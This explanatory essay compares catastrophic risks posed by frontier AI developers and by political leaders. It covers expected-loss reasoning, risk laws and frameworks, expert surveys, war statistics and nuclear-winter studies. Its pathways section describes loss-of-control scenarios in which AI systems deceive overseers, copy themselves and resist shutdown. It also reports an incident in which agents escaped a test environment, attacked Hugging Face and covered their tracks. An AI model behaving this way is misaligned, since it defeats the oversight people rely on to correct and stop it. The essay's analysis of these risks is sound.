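# How to compare the catastrophic risks posed by AI developers and by political leaders

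## What does it mean to compare the risks posed by AI developers and by political leaders?

Comparing the catastrophic risks posed by AI developers and by political leaders means asking how much harm each group could do, how likely that harm is, and how much of it would happen anyway. The two groups hold very different kinds of power. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who work on them think these systems could one day kill everyone. Presidents, prime ministers and dictators control armies, police forces and laws, and some have used them to kill millions.

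The question moved from specialist circles into general politics in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (AFP, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him, and Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). On 23 September the heads of both companies addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called badly managed AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of losing control of the future (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

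The people building AI were calling it dangerous and asking governments for help, but Donald Trump, the US president, dismissed their warnings. He blamed the warnings on "negative" forces, and a day later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In a post that Business Standard quoted in *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This disagreement doesn't establish which side poses the greater danger, because a chief executive who warns of a risk may still be its main source, and a president may be right to dismiss it.

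### The basic terms

An actor is a person, company or government whose decisions can cause, permit or prevent harm. A president who builds no AI systems is still an actor, because a president can decide what others may build. A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and their closest Chinese competitors.

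A pathway is the chain of events that leads from an actor's decision to a harm, often through people the actor has never met. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a case from October 1962, when US warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had begun. On this account, the captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered a nuclear attack, but the pathway starts with them because Kennedy had ordered the blockade and Khrushchev had sent the submarines.

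A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, though laws and studies set very different thresholds. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, and humanity recovered, so it was a catastrophe but not an existential one. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a tyrant could in principle cause one and leave most people alive.

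Expected loss is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Take an imaginary leader and an imaginary developer, with invented numbers, and count only deaths. The leader has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 2 million people and a 1% chance of starting one that kills 50 million:

0.10 × 2,000,000 + 0.01 × 50,000,000 = 700,000 expected deaths

The developer has one chance in 10,000 of building a system that kills all 8 billion people alive:

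0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

The developer comes out slightly worse, even though it has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of killing nobody. Halving the probability of catastrophe to one in 20,000 cuts the developer's expected loss to 400,000 deaths, which makes the leader much worse. The ranking therefore depends entirely on which probability is right, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish the two for an event that has never happened.

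### The pathways on each side

AI developers could cause a catastrophe in three main ways: they could lose control of their systems, other people could misuse the systems, or company insiders could use them to seize power. Political leaders could cause one in four main ways: through war, through policies that lead to mass killing or famine, by seizing lasting power, or by failing to regulate a danger.

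Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the usual account, developers train a system toward a measurable goal that poorly represents what they want, and the system pushes it to an extreme, which Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. A small case of the early steps occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, and that no human had told them to attack. Hugging Face defended itself partly with a Chinese AI model, which had fewer restrictions than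 comparable US tools, its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council (reported in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). People eventually regained control of the agents, which they would never do in the catastrophic scenario.

Misuse requires a second actor who wants to do harm but lacks the skill. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system for finding non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including both known agents such as VX and new ones. A candidate molecule is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make it and spread it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The danger of misuse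 depends a good deal on how much the cult fell short of its aim because it lacked knowledge, which AI could supply, and how much because it lacked practical skill.

The insider pathway is the least familiar. In the extreme case, the people who run a developer keep its best systems for themselves and use them to take over a state. Would-be rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could refuse, but someone whose AI systems did that work would need fewer of them. This argument is speculative, with no precedent to check it against. Altman told the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, as The New Republic reported in *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. People who doubt that humans will lose control of AI can also worry about concentrated power.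 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, yet he calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will filter what people read and hear, as TVW reported in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

The ways political leaders could cause a catastrophe are easier to imagine. Leaders start wars, deliberately or by mistake, and since 1945 a war can be nuclear. They can also kill on a huge scale without fighting another state, by ordering massacres or by enforcing policies that starve people, as Stalin and Mao did when they requisitioned grain. A leader may also seize power permanently. Tyranny has so far been temporary because rulers have died and regimes have fallen, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI-driven censorship and mass surveillance could make a concentration of power irreversible. This risk involves AI developers too,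 because the tyrant would probably need systems that a developer built.

They overlap again when a government fails to regulate, which is an omission. The heads of the large US developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026, but in early December Congress was still arguing over drafts, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If a company loses control of a system that a government could have restrained but chose not to, the resulting deaths belong on both lists, and adding the lists together counts them twice. An analyst can avoid this by estimating separately how much lower the risk would have been if the company had stopped and how much lower if the government had stepped in. Both reductions can come close to the whole risk.

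### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

Someone who asks which actor is more dangerous might want to know the worst thing each could do, what each will probably do, what each adds to the risk that exists anyway, or how blameworthy each is. The third is called counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between the risk with an actor's decision and the risk without it.

These can differ completely. Suppose the imaginary developer has rivals ready to build the same system, so if it quit, the chance of extinction would fall only from 10 to 9 in 100,000. Its managers have suppressed their own engineers' warnings. The imaginary leader has an undiagnosed illness that impairs his judgement in a crisis, and any healthy successor would keep the peace.

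| Meaning | Developer | Leader | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst it could do | 8 billion deaths | 50 million deaths | Developer |
| Chance that it causes any of these disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 100 | Leader |
| What it adds to existing risk | 80,000 expected deaths | 700,000 expected deaths | Leader |
| Blame | Hid warnings | Sick without knowing it | Developer |

Two people could agree on every fact in this table and still disagree about who is more dangerous, because one is thinking about the top row and the other about the third. Expected loss does not settle the disagreement, because it combines the top two rows into one number and leaves out both blame and what would have happened anyway.

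Much of the argument is about counterfactual contribution, or how much risk one actor adds beyond what others would create anyway. Trump told CBS in November that "if we don't have it, China's going to have it," as Financial Express reported in *'China has no guardrails'*. If that is true, American restraint does little to improve safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, had already argued the opposite to the Security Council. He said the companies are not trapped in a race, because their own choices create it, as Yeni Safak reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The argument that somebody else would do it also has a logical problem, because every competitor can use it at once. Suppose that if one of five companies quit, any of the others would take its place. By this argument, each company adds almost nothing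 to the risk, even though the five together add all of it.

### Persons, offices and accidents

Trump's remark about a strong and smart president concerns a person, whereas nuclear weapons and the power to sign or veto laws belong to the office. His term ends in January 2029, so a forecast about Trump covers about two years from the end of 2026, while a ten-year forecast about the US presidency has to cover at least one unknown successor. A president's views also change faster than the powers of the office. In November Trump said he did not mind guardrails, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any attempt to constrain the technology, as the Hungarian outlet Infostart reported in *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). He then told NBC that he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had agreed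 that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Τραμπ*. A similar distinction matters for companies, because replacing one chief executive may change very little if the firm carries on, and closing one firm may change very little if its researchers move to a rival.

The risks can also be compared by intent. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional (someone uses AI to do harm), structural (competition pushes everyone to cut corners), accidental, and internal (the system itself pursues the wrong goal). The first three apply quite well to political leaders. A massacre is intentional, an arms race is structural, and a torpedo launched by a crew that wrongly believes a war has begun is closer to an accident. Only the fourth is specific to AI. Intent doesn't change the size of a harm, but it affects blame and the odds of a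 repeat, because a person who means harm and fails can try again, whereas most accidents have no such persistence. Loss of control is hard to classify this way because the company doesn't intend it, but the system might keep trying after a failed attempt.

A comparison is therefore useful only if it specifies who is being compared and over what period. The most workable comparison is between all frontier AI developers, including Chinese ones, and whoever holds the highest political power in each state. Assessing developers as a group avoids making five interchangeable companies look harmless because each is judged separately. But there are nearly 200 national governments and only a handful of developers, so a larger total risk from leaders would not show that a typical leader is more dangerous than a typical developer.

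Ten years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, is a reasonable window for the comparison. Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk for the next decade, and forecasts about AI over a much longer period would be guesswork. A harm that begins within the window counts in full, however long it lasts, so the comparison would include all the harm from a dictatorship that takes hold in 2035 and survives for a century. Estimates for other periods need to be converted to ten years first. For example, a disaster with a constant 1% chance each year has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of happening at least once in ten years.

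## Which criteria do existing laws and risk studies use?

Lawmakers and risk researchers mostly judge a harm by the same few criteria: how badly it hurts each person, how many people it hurts, whether the damage can be undone, and how likely it is. Their thresholds for calling a harm catastrophic differ widely. Under Californian law, an AI incident can count as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for disasters that affect about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. These criteria weren't designed for comparing AI developers with political leaders, so they need some adapting.

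### Human rights and general risk research

The best-known test for companies is in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the commentary to Principle 14, a company judges the severity of its effects on people by their "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Principles aren't legally binding, but campaigners and investors usually hold companies to them.

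In the UN text, "scale" means the gravity of the harm to each victim, and "scope" means the number of victims. In ordinary speech, the scale of a disaster is its total size, so a famine that kills a million people has a far greater scale than a single murder. In the UN sense, the two have much the same scale, because every victim dies, but they differ in scope. Outside the UN text, it is clearer to use "severity" for how badly each person is harmed and "scale" for severity and numbers taken together.

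*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the principles, defines the third term as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before the harm. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can do this. If a company poisons a village, for example, compensating the families doesn't make the deaths remediable.

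The guide also gives severity more weight than probability, which expected loss does not. This mainly helps a company decide which harms to address first. The commentary to Principle 24 treats severity as relative to the other harms that the same company has identified. OpenAI could therefore use the principles to rank its own harms, but not to compare them with Meta's, still less with those of a government, which has separate legal duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights.

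The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies possible disasters rather than conduct. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts them by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extends the scope to future generations. In this version, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, scope also includes trans-generational harms, which last many generations, and pan-generational harms, which affect almost all future people. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is one that is both pan-generational and crushing.

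Bostrom's grid ranks genocide, the crime for which dictators are most notorious, well below human extinction, however many people a particular genocide kills. He wants to single out losses from which humanity can never recover, not to suggest that genocide is minor. A permanent tyranny could be one of those losses. Anyone who adopts the grid therefore accepts that permanence matters more than the number of deaths.

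Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who study how governments handle risk, proposed a longer list of nine criteria in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). The first three are the extent of damage, its probability and the uncertainty about both. Ubiquity is how far the damage spreads geographically, which is close to breadth, or how widely a harm spreads across places and groups of people. Persistency is how long the damage lasts, and reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state. Long-lasting damage is often irreversible, but a pollutant that can linger for decades may still be removable by an expensive clean-up. The remaining criteria are delay before the damage appears, unfairness in who bears it, and the potential to provoke social conflict.

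Klinke and Renn used the criteria to sort hazards into classes named after Greek myths. The Sword of Damocles class contains hazards with vast possible damage and a tiny probability, such as nuclear power stations. Long-lived pollutants are in the Pandora's Box class because they spread widely and persist. A nuclear war that nobody wants would fit the Damocles class fairly well. Loss of control over AI fits less well, because nobody knows whether its probability is tiny.

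### AI law

Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act contains eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to add a use of AI, such as screening job applicants, to the act's list of high-risk uses. They include the intensity of the possible harm, whether it could affect many people or disproportionately affect one group, how autonomously the system acts, and any imbalance of power between the people affected and whoever deploys the system. They also include the size and likelihood of the benefits, which hardly any other framework includes.

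The Commission also asks whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome, but harm to health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible. This rule protects people whose injuries a company might otherwise dismiss as temporary. It also makes reversibility nearly useless for comparing grave harms, because it treats a broken arm and a death alike.

The EU has different criteria for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code covers "systemic" risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

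The code then lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic but aren't required. Two of these are that the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and that a few actors or events could cause disproportionately large effects. A risk can therefore be systemic even if its damage is easy to repair and causing it takes thousands of people. The criterion about few actors comes closest to what people fear in both dictators and AI executives, but it concerns how few people could cause the harm, so it doesn't help decide which of them is more dangerous.

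California and New York use numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York's legislature originally set the thresholds in its RAISE Act at 100 people or $1 billion, but later amendments largely adopted California's definition, including the lower figure of 50 people.

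Fifty casualties is a low bar for "catastrophic", but it makes sense in a law that mainly requires large developers to publish their plans for managing risk and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own plan, which would be far too small for a real catastrophe. The words "single incident" matter more for comparing developers with political leaders. A mass surveillance state takes years to build, so the harm it causes would not count under this definition even if it ruined millions of lives.

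### How developers choose which risks to plan for

Developers also have their own criteria. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta had published a very similar list two months earlier.

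"Net new" means that the harm would not be feasible, or not on that scale, without frontier AI. This is a crude version of counterfactual contribution, and the only one in any of these frameworks. But it compares a world with frontier AI to a world without it, so it does not measure how much risk OpenAI adds when its rivals are building similar systems. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more troubling. A gradual concentration of power might well be irremediable, but it is hard to see how a company would test a model for it before release.

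Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the frameworks often used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young industry, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also measure companies' written promises rather than their actions. Even so, outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much danger each company accepts.

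### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to rank 24 categories of AI risk. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, and members can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category.

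For every risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the top five risks without new precautions:

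| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order of these five means very little, because three of them tie and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. The two columns also measure different things. False information is in the top five despite a much lower chance of catastrophe than the others, so its average must come more from harms that are bad but not catastrophic.

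The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and five remained above 10% with precautions. But harm could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify. They also caution that domain experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

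Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe depend heavily on how the term is defined, so a figure means little without its definition. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The highest figure in the Delphi study is about 60 times the top of that range.

### Two scales of harm

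Even scales designed specifically for AI differ over what belongs at the top. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, took a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft and adapted it to AI systems. Their scale has six levels, and its death tolls compare with the Delphi study's as follows:

| Level | Delphi study | Wisakanto and colleagues |
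|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injuries at most | At least 1 death |
| 2 | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | At least 20 |
| 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | At least 700 |
| 4 | Up to 1 million deaths | At least 40,000 |
| 5 | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | At least 3.5 million |
| 6 | No such level | At least 500 million |

Wisakanto and colleagues set their boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it) and rounding the results. The second level starts at about 21 deaths, the third at 21 × 34 = 714, the fourth at 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each level covers a wider range than the one below. They give the September 11 attacks as an example of level 3, the Iraq War of level 4 and the Second World War of level 5, and put a third world war at level 6.

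A war that kills 2 million people would score 5, the maximum, on the Delphi scale but only 4 on the six-level scale. Human extinction would also score 5 on the Delphi scale, though it would kill 4,000 times as many people. This hardly matters when experts compare misinformation with cyberattacks, but it is a serious problem when they compare a dictator who might kill millions with a developer whose system might kill everyone, because both score 5. The six-level scale separates these two, but it gives the same level to the death of 500 million people, from which humanity could recover, and the death of all 8 billion.

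Putting deaths and financial losses on one scale creates another problem, because it implies a dollar value for each death. In the Delphi study, $100 billion in losses and a million deaths both reach the catastrophic level, which works out at $100,000 per death. The lowest level of the other scale starts at one death or $10 million in damage. California's thresholds imply about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. I doubt anyone intended these figures as prices for a human life, but they determine how a financial crash ranks against a massacre.

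Political harms are even harder to place. The Delphi scale puts an authoritarian takeover at level 4, the same level as up to a million deaths. It puts a worldwide democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in (a state of affairs that is extremely hard for anyone to change) at level 5. Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If they are right, their scale badly understates the severity of an outcome that either a power-hungry president or a power-hungry executive could cause.

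### What the frameworks leave out

The table below shows how each framework handles the main criteria. "Combined" means the framework counts harm per person and the number of people together.

| Framework | Applies to | Harm to each person | Number and spread | Reversibility | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations principles | Business conduct | "Scale" | "Scope" | Yes | Secondary |
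| Bostrom (2013) | Possible disasters | Yes | Yes, including future generations | Only through duration | Yes |
| Klinke and Renn | Hazards | Combined | Ubiquity | Yes, with persistency separate | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 7(2) | Uses of AI | Intensity | Many people, or one group | Yes | Partly, through past harm and expected use |
| EU code of practice | Risks from advanced models | No separate criterion | Spread at scale | Contributes only | Estimated separately |
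| SB 53 and RAISE | Single AI incidents | Death or serious injury | More than 50 people | No | Foreseeable and material |
| OpenAI (2025) | Model capabilities | Death or grave injury | Thousands of people | Yes, unless instantaneous | Plausible |
| Saeri and colleagues | Categories of AI risk | Combined | Combined | Only in some examples | Yes |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Scenarios for an AI system | Combined | Combined | Only in some examples | Yes |

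These frameworks assess a hazard, a product or a company's behaviour. None of them compares rival actors or estimates each actor's counterfactual contribution. In the Delphi study, for example, the category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both national weapons programmes and lone individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, so the 21% figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from governments. Where the study does consider governments separately, it groups them with regulators and standards bodies and assesses how vulnerable they are and how responsible they are for fixing the problem.

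The AI laws also leave out much of what makes political leaders dangerous. The EU AI Act covers police forces and other public authorities that use AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If a president lawfully ordered the armed forces to use an AI system and the system killed thousands of civilians by mistake, neither law's criteria would apply to the order. These exclusions are understandable, since a state legislature, for example, can't regulate the US Army, but they cover military action, where leaders have the most power to kill.

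International criminal law applies to heads of state. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court decide which cases are grave enough to pursue partly by the scale, nature, manner and impact of the crimes. But they apply these criteria to alleged past crimes, not to the chance that a leader will start a disastrous war. No equivalent of SB 53 requires a president to publish a plan for avoiding one. The fact that AI developers face catastrophic-risk laws and presidents don't is therefore poor evidence that developers are the greater danger.

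## How many people could be harmed, how badly and where?

Political leaders have already caused catastrophes that killed tens of millions of people, and a large nuclear war could kill billions. No AI system has yet caused deaths on this scale. The concern about AI developers is that their future systems might, and in the extreme case might kill everyone. Political leaders probably couldn't kill everyone even if they used every nuclear weapon in existence.

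### What leaders have done

Estimates of deaths in the Second World War mostly fall between 50 million and 85 million. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1940, so the war killed roughly 2% to 4% of humanity.

The range is wide partly because several governments kept poor records or lied. The official Soviet toll was 7 million under Stalin, 20 million under Khrushchev and about 27 million by 1990. Estimates for China differ by about 10 million because much of the country had no working system for registering deaths. Historians also disagree about which deaths should count as war deaths. Japan began its full-scale invasion of China in 1937, two years before Germany invaded Poland. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps 2 to 3 million people far from most of the fighting.

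The famine of China's Great Leap Forward killed between 15 million and 55 million people from 1959 to 1961, and many estimates are near 30 million. Mao Zedong had forced farmers into communes and demanded huge increases in output. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state based its share of the grain on those figures, and villagers starved. The toll was about 0.5% to 1.8% of a world population of 3 billion, but 2% to 8% of China's.

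Demographers calculate this toll as excess deaths, the deaths that occurred minus those expected in normal years. Both numbers are uncertain. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the toll by 650,000 a year, or nearly 2 million over three years. Unregistered deaths affect the toll more. Estimates based on officially recorded deaths are near the bottom of the range, while the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked from Communist Party archives, estimated at least 45 million. Some popular figures are too high because they include tens of millions of babies who would have been born in normal years but weren't.

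The war killed more people, but it resulted from decisions by many leaders in many countries, whereas the famine followed largely from the policies of one government. Dividing responsibility for the war's deaths among Hitler, Japan's leaders and everyone else requires more than the total death toll. It requires estimating how many people would have died if each had acted differently.

A death is no worse when fewer people are alive, so the absolute number of deaths is the right measure of lives lost. The share of world population killed is a better guide to how badly a disaster strains the societies that survive it. A war that killed the same share of today's 8 billion people as the upper estimates for the Second World War would kill about 240 to 300 million.

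### Why an average year says little about the worst case

A few wars account for most of the deaths in war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Aaron Clauset, 2019) models the sizes of wars with a power law, a distribution in which enormous events are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Adult heights follow a bell curve fairly closely, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, but a war can easily be ten times as deadly as a typical one and is occasionally hundreds of times as deadly.

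*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives the numbers for 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the fitted chance that a war reaches a size of x or more is:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

On this curve, half of these wars kill more than about 26,000 people in battle, 7% kill more than a million and 2% kill more than 10 million. Wars at least ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times as rare, so the deadliest wars account for most of the battle deaths. By a standard result for such curves, all the wars together kill, on average, only about twice as many people as the single deadliest war. The data count only battle deaths, so they leave out most of the civilians who died in the Second World War and everyone who died in Mao's famine.

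The curve also has no finite average. Each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it, and the sum grows without limit. That can't be literally true, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), found the same problem in a much longer record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Their solution was to stretch the scale. If L is the smallest toll in the data, H is the whole human population and Y is a war's toll, they work with:

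Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

A death toll of one million barely changes on the new scale. With a population of 8 billion, a toll of 4 billion becomes about 5.5 billion, and a toll of nearly everyone goes towards infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit the power law to these stretched numbers, which have no upper limit, and then convert back to get a finite "shadow" mean. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that the average casualties in the historical record severely understate this true mean. This is because the record is short compared with the time between the largest wars, so it probably doesn't contain the worst one that could happen.

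For the same reason, a quiet period is weak evidence of low risk. Clauset points out that averages from a power law can drift for a long time in ways that look like a trend, so it is hard to tell a real move towards peace from a lucky run. A leader's peaceful decade therefore reveals little about the worst war that leader could start. The short record of AI developers isn't very reassuring either.

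These methods are seriously limited because they assume that the same process produced the wars of the Roman Empire and those of the twentieth century, and that the curve fitted to those wars also holds for wars far larger than any ever fought. Such a curve cannot show whether any existing weapon could kill 5 billion people, which depends on physics, agriculture and how governments would behave.

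### What a nuclear war could do

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Bombs on cities would start firestorms, which could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, so harvests would fail in countries that had not been bombed.

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. These are four of the team's scenarios:

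| Soot (million tonnes) | Attackers | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

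In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8°C, and the calories from major crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The team used the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion, so 5.3 billion people is about 80% of humanity. Adding the last two columns could count some people twice, because the model doesn't remove people killed by the bombs before it counts the hungry.

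The famine estimates assume that all international trade in food stops, people eat the stored food in the first year, and half of the grain that normally feeds livestock goes to humans. They also assume that each country then gives as many of its people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive, and gives the rest nothing. The toll could be higher, because real governments would hardly be this efficient and the model omits radiation and the war's effects on fuel and fertiliser. It could also be lower, because the model leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods such as mushrooms and seaweed that need little light.

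Trade would greatly affect the death toll. The team found that there would be enough food for everyone after the 47-million-tonne war if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food and shared it equally across the world. Most of the 2.5 billion deaths would therefore depend on the decisions of both the leaders who started the war and other leaders who then blocked food exports. Equal sharing is very unlikely in a frightened world, but even partial trade could save a huge number of people.

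*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a review of the evidence by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It includes no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the final harm to society. The greatest uncertainties concern fires and human behaviour. Modern buildings contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and nobody knows how rubble would burn or how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere, where it would last for years instead of washing out within weeks.

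The committee also thought that some earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large attacks. At the launch, it asked researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The committee's own scenario for a war between major powers uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the Rutgers team's largest war. But halving the warheads might not halve the soot, since 500 weapons produce nearly a third as much as 4,400 in the team's scenarios.

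The figure of five billion deaths therefore comes from one severe scenario, and the National Academies doubt that anyone can yet give a precise toll for any particular nuclear war. But direct deaths alone reach 360 million in the largest scenario, several times the toll of the Second World War. Leaders could cause the deadliest catastrophe on record even if the soot never rose high enough to cause a famine.

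### How AI could kill on this scale

The routes from AI to mass death are much less certain, because some of them require systems that don't exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how protections might fail, breaks them into steps. Something has to go wrong, the damage has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to fail to recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. The paper presents no new experiments and estimates no probabilities, but its approach helps show where arguments about AI often jump from the claim that a system could do terrible damage to the claim that it could kill everyone. People live in many places, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so an argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain how the harm would reach them all.

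In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

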